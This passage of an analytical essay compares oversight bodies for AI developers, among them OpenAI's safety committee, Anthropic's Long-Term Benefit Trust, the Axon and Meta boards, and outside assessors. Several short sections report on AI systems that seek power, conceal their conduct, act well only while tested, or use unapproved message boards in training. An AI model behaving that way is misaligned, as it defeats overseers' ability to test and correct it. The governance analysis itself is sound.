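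The committee should at least learn more than the board of 2023 did. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything that its directors regularly receive, plus any further information they get about safety and security. The Foundation can also call on the company's staff, research and models without payment, to the extent that it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. These are strong rights on paper. But much of what reaches the directors still comes from management, and employees may be reluctant to fill the gaps if they fear for their jobs. (Three former employees claim that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, which the company denies, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment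 to safety* (2026).)

### Two boards with mostly the same members

OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight directors of the Foundation after the restructuring: Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo, Kolter, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and Taylor chairs both boards.

This overlap weakens the Foundation's most general power, which is to remove the company's board for neglecting the mission, because the seven shared directors would mostly be voting on their own dismissal. They also have to keep two sets of duties separate. As directors of the Foundation they serve only the mission, but as directors of the company they must weigh shareholders' interests in everything except safety and security. Not For Private Gain argues that even conscientious people probably couldn't do this consistently, and that the Foundation's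 control would become meaningless if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company. The shared directors must take annual training on the difference between these duties from the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

Altman's double role is especially awkward because, as a director of the Foundation, he helps choose the company board that can dismiss him as chief executive.

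Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen calls the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 was arguably an attempt to do so, but its failure mostly supports Weissman's view.

Shared directors have an advantage, however, because they know what the company is planning. The outsiders on the old board often did not, and a Foundation board of only outsiders might again learn of important launches too late. A few directors who serve only the Foundation but have full access to the company's meetings seem a reasonable compromise, if there are enough of them to influence a vote. The attorneys general asked for very few. Delaware requires two such directors within a year of the restructuring, including the committee's chair. California's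 memorandum is slightly stricter, since the second must be a "current" director. Read literally, this means that a director already serving in October 2025 had to leave the company's board, and that a new recruit would not count.

If the committee refused to approve a model and management wanted to release it anyway, the Foundation could go to court to enforce the contract or, if its own board were willing, replace the company's directors. If the Foundation did nothing, an attorney general could sue its directors for failing in their duty to the mission. This last step is the most credible part of the arrangement because it does not depend on anyone at OpenAI. But it is slow, and an attorney general would first have to find out about the dispute. A ruling against the company months later could not undo the model's effects.

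Unlike the board of 2023, the committee can refuse a release without removing anybody or having to persuade hundreds of employees to accept a new leader. But if it blocked the company's main product for a year, staff and investors could pressure it much as they pressured the old board.

### Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a widely used method of training models on human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both the nonprofit's and the company's boards, but according to the OpenAI Foundation he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He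 is therefore the second Foundation director who is not also a director of the company, which meets Delaware's condition but not the literal wording of California's.

He kept his government post and will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This limits the conflict of interest, but the government loses one of its most experienced people for that work.

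Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gives a bleak account of his reasons. He thinks AI systems may soon be able to automate AI research entirely, in anything from several months to several years. Improvements in AI would then directly produce more and better automated researchers, and this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Developers also train their models to get as much reward as they can, which he thinks could lead the models to seek power and hide what they are doing. He puts the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years, and stresses that these numbers are subjective. (By November he was warning of a "material risk of AI takeover" within six to twelve months, according to Zvi, in *AI #194*.)

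Christiano does not think that the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he says his appointment is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices. The committee therefore has a member who understands the technical questions and has said publicly that current efforts fall short. But he has only one vote, and the committee also includes directors who sit on the company's board.

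### Has the committee ever stopped anything?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of the committee halting or delaying a release. The committee has the final say on new models such as GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), which is based on TechCrunch's coverage. It therefore presumably approved Astra's release in the week before Christiano joined. When OpenAI shelved the next version later that month, the company's head of safety systems explained the decision. Neither CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* nor *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) mentions the committee.

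The committee may still have demanded changes in private, or influenced what management proposed, since a veto can have that effect without being used. Kolter told the Associated Press in late 2025 that the committee could request delays, but he would not say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The public record would look the same if the committee had approved everything management proposed.

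Christiano writes that the world should judge AI developers by externally verifiable behaviour. Outsiders cannot yet judge OpenAI's committee that way. The company could make this possible without revealing trade secrets by disclosing, after each major release, whether the committee voted, what it required and whether any member dissented.

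## Does it help to let an independent trust choose the directors?

Anthropic lets an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose most of its directors. The trustees have no money in the company, so they should be more willing than investors to appoint directors who would give up some profit for safety. The trust has existed since 2023, but Anthropic rearranged the powers around it in 2026 while preparing to sell shares to the public.

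On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies must submit before selling shares to the public. Trading began on 19 November, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Some commercial terms had changed by then. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares instead of 825 million, at $83 each, above the range it had announced, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The rules on who controls the company appear unchanged since October, at least on the points that Libnanews' *Anthropic* covers from the final prospectus.

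### Trustees without shares

The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees themselves, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Anthropic says the trustees consult the company on these elections and have no financial stake in it. By comparison, each of the seven co-founders has at least 240 million shares, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion at the offer price, though Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity.

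Formally, the company cannot dismiss a trustee who annoys it, which is a large part of structural independence. But a trustee's independence also depends on what the trustee hopes to do next. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that Cuéllar did anything improper as a trustee. Still, a trustee who wants a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to avoid quarrels with its management. Requiring trustees to wait a few years before joining the company would be an easy way to reduce this problem.

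After Cuéllar left, the trust consisted of Neil Buddy Shah, its chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October, which left one seat empty.

### What each class of share can do

The trust's power comes from a single share, which elects and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors. It belongs to one of five classes:

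| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which includes electing the other three directors | None |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four directors, with no vote on general matters | None |
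| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders can win any general vote with their Class F share. Its weight adjusts automatically to stay at 50.1 percent of the vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Their Class A shares, roughly an eighth of all shares outstanding, raise their combined vote somewhat. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which first reported the plan, noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before.

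Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can usually decide. If they cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). A serious split among the founders, perhaps over safety, could therefore let outside investors decide a general vote.

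Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares the share classes with those of the New York Times. The newspaper is probably the closest precedent for the trust, because a family trust has elected most of the listed company's directors for decades. Unlike the family, Anthropic's trustees don't have their names and wealth tied to the company, which makes them more impartial but perhaps also less willing to endure a long fight.

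### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. The trustees want three more months of testing, and the founders want to release the model next week.

The trustees cannot order a delay because, as Popular AI points out, the registration statement explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They can advise the company's leaders to wait. If the leaders refuse, the trustees have to hope that the board takes up the question and that the directors they chose agree with them.

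The trust fills four seats and the founders can fill three, so the trust's side should win. But these four people are directors with duties to the company, and the trustees cannot tell them how to vote. One of them might find the founders' case persuasive. The trust could then remove that director, but this would not be enough. Under the charter that applied in early October 2026, the chief executive breaks ties on the board (provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest), and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is one of the founders. If the same rule still applies, the vote could go in any of these ways:

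| Situation | For delay | For release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four of the trust's directors want a delay | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| One of the four sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | Release |
| The trust removes that director and has no replacement | 3 | 3 | Release, on the chief executive's vote |
| The trust has a replacement who wants a delay | 4 | 3 | Delay |

This assumes that all three of the other directors support the founders. Before the listing, two of them were Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Investors holding preferred shares had elected the third, Yasmin Razavi, who might well have decided independently of the founders. After the listing, the founders can use their Class F share to fill all three seats with people they trust.

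The trust may have less control over the seventh director than the seat count suggests. It reportedly needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove this director, although neither The Tech Portal nor Libnanews mentions such a condition. If the condition exists, the trust freely controls three seats, the founders control three, and the committee must also accept whoever holds the deciding vote. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to a Reuters article carried by KSL.com. She might not be able to block a candidate alone, but the trust would have to negotiate with a committee that includes one of its opponents in the dispute. The trust also could not remove a seventh director who had sided with the founders unless the committee agreed.

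A founder can sit on Anthropic's nominating committee partly because of the trust. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally expects independent directors to handle nominations but exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of its board, and it uses the exemption only for this committee, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

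The board also has a safety and risk committee, which could review the model before the full board does. How much the committee would help in this dispute depends on whether it can block a release by itself, as OpenAI's safety committee can. If it can only advise the full board, it may strengthen the case for waiting, but the trust's directors would still need four votes.

### Appointing directors takes longer than deciding

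The trust works best if it has already chosen directors who will insist on caution. If it has chosen badly, it can correct the mistake only by finding someone new, checking them for conflicts of interest and persuading them to join the board in the middle of a dispute, and the company could release a model well before then.

The trust does not seem to move quickly. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and loops found his seat still empty on 7 October. The trust had little reason to hurry if the board had no serious disagreements. But for those four and a half months, the board matched the third row of the table, with three directors on each side and a chief executive who could break the tie.

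The trust's majority had lasted little more than a month when Kreps left. The trust had reached it on 14 April by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its four appointees were apparently Narasimhan, Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, but loops works out by elimination that the trust did. The trust was not late in reaching a majority, since the original plan was for it to gain the right to elect one by 2027, but it was slow to restore that majority after Kreps left.

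The trust has also had trouble filling its own seats. Two of the five were empty before Stubbs joined in October, which left three people responsible for choosing a majority of the board at a company that was about to be worth more than a trillion dollars.

A trust that acts slowly needs early warning. Anthropic must notify the trustees before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and before a majority of its shares changes hands. Requiring notice of these steps is sensible because they could put a model or the whole company beyond the trust's reach. An ordinary release probably doesn't count as a transfer, because customers use the model without receiving a copy of it. The trustees may still hear about releases informally, since they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about risk. But if they have no right to advance notice of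 a release, they could learn of it too late to change the board, or even to speak to the directors they chose.

The power to appoint directors has one large advantage over a veto on releases because it extends to everything the board controls. Four determined directors could stop a training run, restrict the use of a model inside the company, or demand records that management would rather withhold. They could also dismiss the chief executive, which the trust cannot do itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. OpenAI's committee has clearer power over releases, but it is uncertain how much it can do about anything else. The trust's indirect power suits slower decisions, such as how much to spend on safety research or who should succeed Dario Amodei, but it is very poorly suited to stopping a release planned for next week.

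There appears to be no public sign that the trust's directors have outvoted the founders, or that the trust has removed anyone from the board. The trust's advice may have changed some decisions in private. It may also have appointed directors who get on well with the founders and seldom see a reason to oppose them.

### Who can overrule the trust

The lawyers who designed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust let a large enough supermajority of stockholders amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this as a failsafe against the trustees' actions. The share of votes required would rise over time, because the lawyers thought that stockholders needed protection at first, when nobody had much experience with the arrangement, but that the company's commitment should become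 firmer as its technology became more powerful.

It is reasonable to give stockholders some failsafe against bad trustees. The public does not elect trustees, and they might appoint incompetent directors or use their position for a cause of their own. But stockholders could also use the failsafe against good trustees, and they are most likely to want to when the trust is costing them a lot of money.

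According to a Harvard Law School paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's, but the investors' power to terminate the trust is a serious weakness. The obvious danger then was that large investors would act together to remove the trustees. The founders have since become much more important in any stockholder vote because of their Class F share.

The main conclusion about control in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Most press accounts of the prospectus do not say how large a majority this takes. In the example, the founders would probably not need to overrule the trust if they could win over one of its directors. But if all four directors held firm, the founders could ask the employees to help them change the trust's powers.

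The employees might refuse. Some of them presumably chose Anthropic because of its promises about safety, and they might trust the trustees' judgement in a dispute over testing. However, nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman against the board in 2023, and Anthropic's employees also have a lot of money at stake. Most can sell only a small part of their shares in the first months after the listing, so they too would lose money if a delay hurt the share price. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to overrule the directors, but Anthropic employees who side with the founders can apparently achieve something similar by voting.

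Weakening the trust would still take time and attract attention. The founders would have to tell employees why they wanted to weaken a body that the company had created to hold itself accountable, and some of that explanation would probably reach the press. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise does not legally limit the Class F share, but it would make the change more embarrassing and harder to defend in public.

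Somebody also needs to be able to act if the trustees neglect their job. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's designers, who say the trust agreement gives this role to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. They don't list members of the public. If the trustees appointed timid directors year after year, the company and these stockholders would be best placed to go to court, but they would also have gained from those appointments.

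### When the founders leave

The founders' extra votes can end. If the company that holds the Class F share has fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. After that transition, Anthropic cancels the Class F share and the employees' Class E shares without payment. All seven founders were still at Anthropic five years after they started it, so this may be a long way off.

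Once the Class F share is gone, ordinary Class A holders elect the three remaining directors and decide general matters. The trust can still choose the majority as long as its Class T share exists. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic then, in the sense that no other group could match its influence over the board. According to Reuters, the board would also become staggered, which normally means that only some directors are up for election each year. This makes it harder for new investors to take over the board quickly.

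This order is a little odd from a safety perspective, because the trust has the least power over the founders while they are in charge and gains its greatest influence only after most of them have left. If AI systems can soon automate AI research, as Christiano thinks possible, Anthropic may make its most important decisions about risk long before the trust has its full power.

The founders would presumably answer that they are the right people to make those decisions. The filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. That may be true. They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have built their company around concern about AI risk. But an oversight body is supposed to help when the people in charge turn out to be wrong, so the founders' good reputation can't be the main reason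 to think this one works.

### Protection from investors or from founders?

Defenders of the trust mostly value it for protecting the company from investor pressure. In an ordinary listed company, shareholders who are angry about a delayed product can vote out the directors responsible. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot remove the trust's four directors, and Anthropic warns them in the filing that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests. If the founders and the trust agree on a costly delay, outside investors can complain or sell their shares, but they are unlikely to reverse it.

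This protection seems real, but the trust has contributed less to it since the listing, because the founders can now outvote all other shareholders on general matters even if the trustees do nothing. The trust adds the most when the founders themselves want to go too fast or after they have left, though its power is more obvious in the second case.

Critics object first to the secrecy. In early October neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, although the company's charter implied that the trust had signed the voting agreement. loops worried that this agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways, and thought that the listing might make both documents public. The prospectus now describes the main powers, which partly addresses the complaint. But the exact wording still matters, because one clause about consent or removal can decide who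 controls a seventh vote.

The second objection is that the trustees know too little about AI safety. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields its trustees come from, but none of the four trustees in late October was known mainly for work on it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The directors it has chosen also fit that description, since they have mostly run large businesses.

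## What can an advisory panel achieve without the power to decide?

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, an advisory panel can't even try to replace directors who ignore it. But its advice can still change a decision if the company learns something from it or has promised to answer it, or if other people will find out that the company ignored it.

### How advice takes effect

A company may fix a problem it has overlooked as soon as somebody points it out. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018 to advise it on AI. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) suggests that this kind of influence depends heavily on timing. The members wanted to hear about products before Axon began designing them, because later changes could be too expensive.

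The board's members also needed candid answers from Axon's engineers. They got these partly by signing non-disclosure agreements, which let them discuss a product publicly only after Axon had announced it. At the early meetings, Axon's staff presented so much material that the members had little time to discuss it. This improved once Axon sent briefings in advance and a centre at New York University began to staff the board.

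Supplying knowledge works much less well if managers already understand the risk and want to go ahead. Requiring the company to reply to the panel can then help a little. Managers who have to publish their reasons for rejecting a recommendation need reasons that outsiders will take seriously, and accepting the recommendation may be easier. For this to work, the panel has to ask for something specific, the company needs a deadline, and somebody has to check later whether it did what it promised. Otherwise the company can reply that it will consider the matter and then do nothing.

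An advisory panel can put public pressure on a company only if outsiders hear of their disagreement, so it needs the right to publish its advice even when the company would rather it didn't, and members who can risk annoying the company. Members can also resign and explain why. That may get more attention than a report, but it leaves the company with fewer critics inside, and each member can do it only once.

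### Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, who would meet four times that year to discuss difficult subjects such as face recognition. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher on the council, wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that the members were going to spend a whole day testing a face recognition policy that Google had drafted internally. The council would therefore have influenced Google mainly by supplying knowledge.

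Google hoped its AI ethics council would help it avoid press scandals and employee protests, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019). It ended the council on 4 April 2019, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. More than 2,000 employees had demanded that Google remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank that had opposed LGBT rights, according to ABC7 News' *Google dissolves artificial intelligence ethics board in response to outcry* (2019). Another member resigned, and a drone company executive's membership revived worries about military uses of AI, as Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reports.

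The episode mostly shows how easily a company can dissolve a panel when it picks all the members and owes them nothing. Google did it by adding a note to its original blog post. We can't tell from this whether Google would have followed the council's advice. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) describes how Elon Musk, after buying Twitter, announced a new content moderation body and dissolved the company's existing advisory council two months later. Fixed terms and a contract would have made either council harder to dissolve, but they wouldn't have made Google's choice of members more popular with its staff.

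### Axon's board

Axon's board lasted four years and seems to have had influence for most of that time. In 2019 it advised Axon not to put face recognition on body cameras, because the technology was not reliable enough and made more mistakes with women and people of colour. Axon agreed, though this may have been a fairly small concession, since it had told the board that none of its staff were working on such a product. The members also say they persuaded Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media (Policing Project, *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*, 2022).

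The board faced a harder test in 2021, when Axon told it of a plan to develop a Taser for drones and robots. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) reports that the board spent more than a year on the idea and limited itself to the use it found most persuasive, in which police would fire a Taser from a drone instead of shooting an armed person. The board designed a pilot programme with many safeguards, including a lock that would prevent firing without a supervisor's approval. In May 2022 it voted eight to four against even this pilot. The majority accepted that the drones might save lives but doubted that police departments would keep to the rules.

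Less than three weeks later, after a gunman had killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for use against school shooters. The board had never evaluated this use. Axon had promised in writing to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them, but it told the members of its plan only shortly before the announcement. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, says he "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting it (The Markup, *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

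Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the project the same day. According to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), Smith said that he had wanted to start a conversation and that the discussion had given Axon a deeper appreciation of the issues. Given the timing, the resignations were probably the main cause of the halt, but the announcement had also alarmed other people. Neither the vote nor the promise to consult had been enough to stop Axon from going ahead.

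The effect was partly temporary. By 2023 Axon was again describing robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a long-term opportunity, and it bought a drone maker that July, though it had not yet shipped any Taser drones. It had also replaced the ethics board with a council led by one of its own executives, and The Markup found that the old board's reports seemed to have disappeared from the company's website.

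In December 2025 the Edmonton Police Service also announced a trial of body cameras with face recognition, in partnership with Axon (*Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting, while Smith called the trial early-stage research and not a product launch, according to the Daily Herald. The board's advice had held for about six years, which is a respectable result for a body without formal power. The board had left open whether face recognition might become acceptable once it was more accurate, but by 2025 the board no longer existed and couldn't judge whether the technology had improved enough.

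The members had signed non-disclosure agreements, so Friedman and colleagues could publish their account only because Axon had already made the drone public. If Axon had kept working on it quietly, the members could have resigned but not explained why. An adviser to an AI developer could easily be in that position, since companies rarely announce a training run or the internal use of a model beforehand. An exception to these agreements that let advisers report serious risks to a public authority would help.

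### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up its Oversight Board after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and reports that people had used Facebook to incite violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The Board's roughly 20 members judge posts by Meta's rules and international human rights law.

Meta funds the Board's trust years ahead, so it can't simply stop paying the members after an awkward ruling. But Meta is still the trust's only contributor, according to *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a Just Security essay by one of the Board's founding members. Meta therefore regains some leverage whenever the trust needs more money. The author thinks this has not compromised the Board's independence, but would prefer a fund supported by the whole industry. Meta also chose many of the first members, including the author, though the Board now recruits its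 own.

Kenji Yoshino says in the law and AI podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) that Meta's Oversight Board has decided more than 200 cases, and that Meta has obeyed every ruling on whether a post stays up. In the case he considers a real test, the Board told Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents. Meta complied, even though Hun Sen might have banned Facebook from the country in response. The Board also recommended that Meta suspend his accounts for six months, which Meta was free to refuse and did.

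Meta only has to reply to the Oversight Board's recommendations. Before joining the Board, Yoshino kept asking whether its decisions were binding, because he did not want to be an ornament. He now thinks its recommendations have had more effect than its decisions. Many of the posts in the Board's cases had stayed up by mistake because nobody had reviewed them properly. For example, Meta's moderators missed a post that used coded language to urge transgender people to kill themselves. A recommendation about training moderators could prevent many such mistakes, whereas the order to remove that post corrected only one. Yoshino also credits the Board with getting Meta to label manipulated media.

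A committee of the Board tracks what Meta does with the Board's recommendations and publishes its assessment. This is better than having Meta assess itself, although the Board also has an interest in reporting a high adoption rate. The Board reports that roughly 75 percent of its recommendations have been adopted "in whole or in part", but this figure counts a small change in wording the same as a major change in policy, and "in part" could mean very little.

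Kate Klonick, a law professor, studied the Board's creation from inside Meta. She told Yoshino that senior people at Meta who had once tried to kill the Board had come to value it, partly because it does hard thinking for the policy team. This suggests that much of the Board's influence comes from supplying knowledge. It may also mean that the Board seldom asks for anything Meta badly wants to refuse.

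In January 2025, Meta made one of its largest policy changes without the Board's consent, loosening its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The founding Board member who wrote for Just Security publicly denounced Meta's retreat from moderation, but the Board had no power to prevent it. The Board's binding power also doesn't cover the design of Meta's products, including the algorithms that determine what people see. A court recently found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law by doing too little to keep children safe, a problem the Board could hardly have dealt with by ruling on a single post.

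Yoshino admits the Board sees Meta only through a "keyhole", though he points out that other outsiders see even less. Other platforms have declined to copy or join it. Klonick says several considered creating their own board but did not think their reputations were bad enough to need one. Yoshino told Frazier and colleagues that rivals had not joined the existing Board because they saw it as Meta's own and could read its published decisions for free. He expects AI companies to hold back too, until they have a crisis of their own.

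### Would a similar board work for AI models?

In 2026, three members of the Oversight Board recommended parts of its design to AI companies. Yoshino and Lemos want boards that rule on specific decisions and apply standards that a company can't change for its own convenience. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel responds to Anthropic's document on the values it wants its Claude models to have. She argues that users also need explanations when a decision seriously affects them, a way to contest harmful answers or unexplained refusals, and an independent body to oversee the company.

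Nossel, Yoshino and Lemos all have an interest in making their Board look like a success, but they are fairly open about its limits. Nossel calls its powers "sharply limited", and Yoshino says that if the Board were starting today, Meta should not be the only company paying for it.

Nossel's proposal suits ordinary complaints about chatbots quite well. If a model refuses to answer reasonable questions about an election, many users will get the same refusal, so a board could study a few examples and publish reasoning that applies to thousands more. If the board finds the refusal unjustified, the company can change how the model behaves.

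The idea is much harder to apply to the release of a dangerous model. If Meta wrongly removes a post, it can usually restore it with little lasting harm. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anybody can copy them and no ruling can get them back. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can still withdraw the model or add safeguards, so Nossel goes a bit too far when she writes that adding missing constraints becomes virtually impossible once Claude is "in the wild". Withdrawing a model doesn't, however, undo a cyber-attack already carried out with it.

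An AI board would therefore have to rule before a release and judge a forecast of what people might do with the model. The Oversight Board can read the post in question, but an AI board would need test results, technical staff and enough time to use them. Axon's board spent more than a year on one product, far longer than a developer would want to wait. In Just Security, the founding member accepts part of this objection and says that a body which only reacts to individual cases after the harm is too slow for AI.

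Choosing the standards is also difficult. Human rights law covers speech in detail but gives little guidance on how good at hacking a model should be allowed to be. Yoshino and Lemos would also accept a company's own commitments as standards, as long as the company can't easily drop them. In February 2026 Anthropic largely removed from its safety framework a promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A board that judged Anthropic by its framework would have lost its most useful rule, unless Anthropic had needed the board's consent or had to give long notice before changing the framework.

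If a developer gave an advisory board binding power to delay a release, the board would be more like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee than an advisory panel, except that its members would come from outside the company.

### Advisers who can alert a regulator

The European Union's AI Act creates a scientific panel of expert advisers. The European Commission selects them, and they must be independent of AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the EU AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

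The Commission, acting through the AI Office, may then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and, if it finds a serious enough risk, restrict the model or order its withdrawal. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs, which partly makes up for its lack of direct access.

The panel still only advises, since the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert. But it advises an authority that earns nothing from the model's release, so its members don't have to persuade the developer, or resign and hope that the press takes an interest. With a similar right, Axon's board could have taken its objections to a regulator as soon as Axon ignored them, and its members could have stayed on to advise about the next product.

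An alert will achieve little if the Commission lacks the staff to investigate or is afraid to confront a large developer. The panel may also learn of a danger only after the model is on sale, because the alert procedure doesn't let it see what happens inside a company. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it treats alerts.

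The United Nations also has a scientific panel, but its task is much more general. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Each year it summarises research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, without prescribing policy. It doesn't review individual companies' decisions and can't require developers to give it information, so it will mostly influence developers through the governments that read its reports.

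## What must outside assessors see, and who should pay them?

An advisory panel mostly judges what a company chooses to show it. An outside assessor can test a developer's claims itself, but only those its access covers. An assessor that can only query a finished model may learn a lot about the model but almost nothing about how the company handles it.

### Five levels of access

Suppose a developer claims that its newest model does not secretly work against the people who run it, and that the company would notice if the model tried.

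An assessor with access only to the public model can look for counterexamples, for instance by giving the model a long task and seeing whether it cheats. METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, has tested Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, according to METR's *Featured Research*. One bad result can refute a claim that a model behaves well, but passing many tests doesn't prove the claim. These tests also happen after release and miss any stronger models the company keeps for its own staff.

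Access to unreleased models solves both of those problems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers shared their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. An assessor can then check the model's apparent reasoning when it does something odd. Assessors also need enough time to design new tests and repair broken ones. Some outside reviewers have had more than 20 working days before a release, but others have had less than a week, which leaves little room for that work.

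Apollo Research (2026) warns that if a deceptive model recognises a test, it could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. This is the main weakness of testing a finished model.

Training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) help with this, because an assessor can see what the training rewarded. If a model earned high scores by hiding its mistakes, its good behaviour in later tests is less reassuring. Apollo Research wants third parties to assess training runs as a standard safety practice. In a September 2026 post, it argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problems behind July's attack on Hugging Face, because those problems arose much earlier. Apollo has an interest in saying so, since it intends to do such assessments itself. But OpenAI has disclosed that its agents were already using unapproved message boards during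 training in May (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Internal records, such as monitoring logs, incident reports and minutes of safety decisions, let an assessor check claims about the company as well as the model. An assessor can test whether a monitor catches bad behaviour, but it needs the logs to learn whether staff had the monitor switched on and whether anybody read its warnings. It also needs records to determine whether a developer followed its own safety framework.

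Talking freely with staff helps an assessor learn what to ask for. An engineer might mention that her team reran a failed test until the model passed, a detail the final write-up may leave out. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots.

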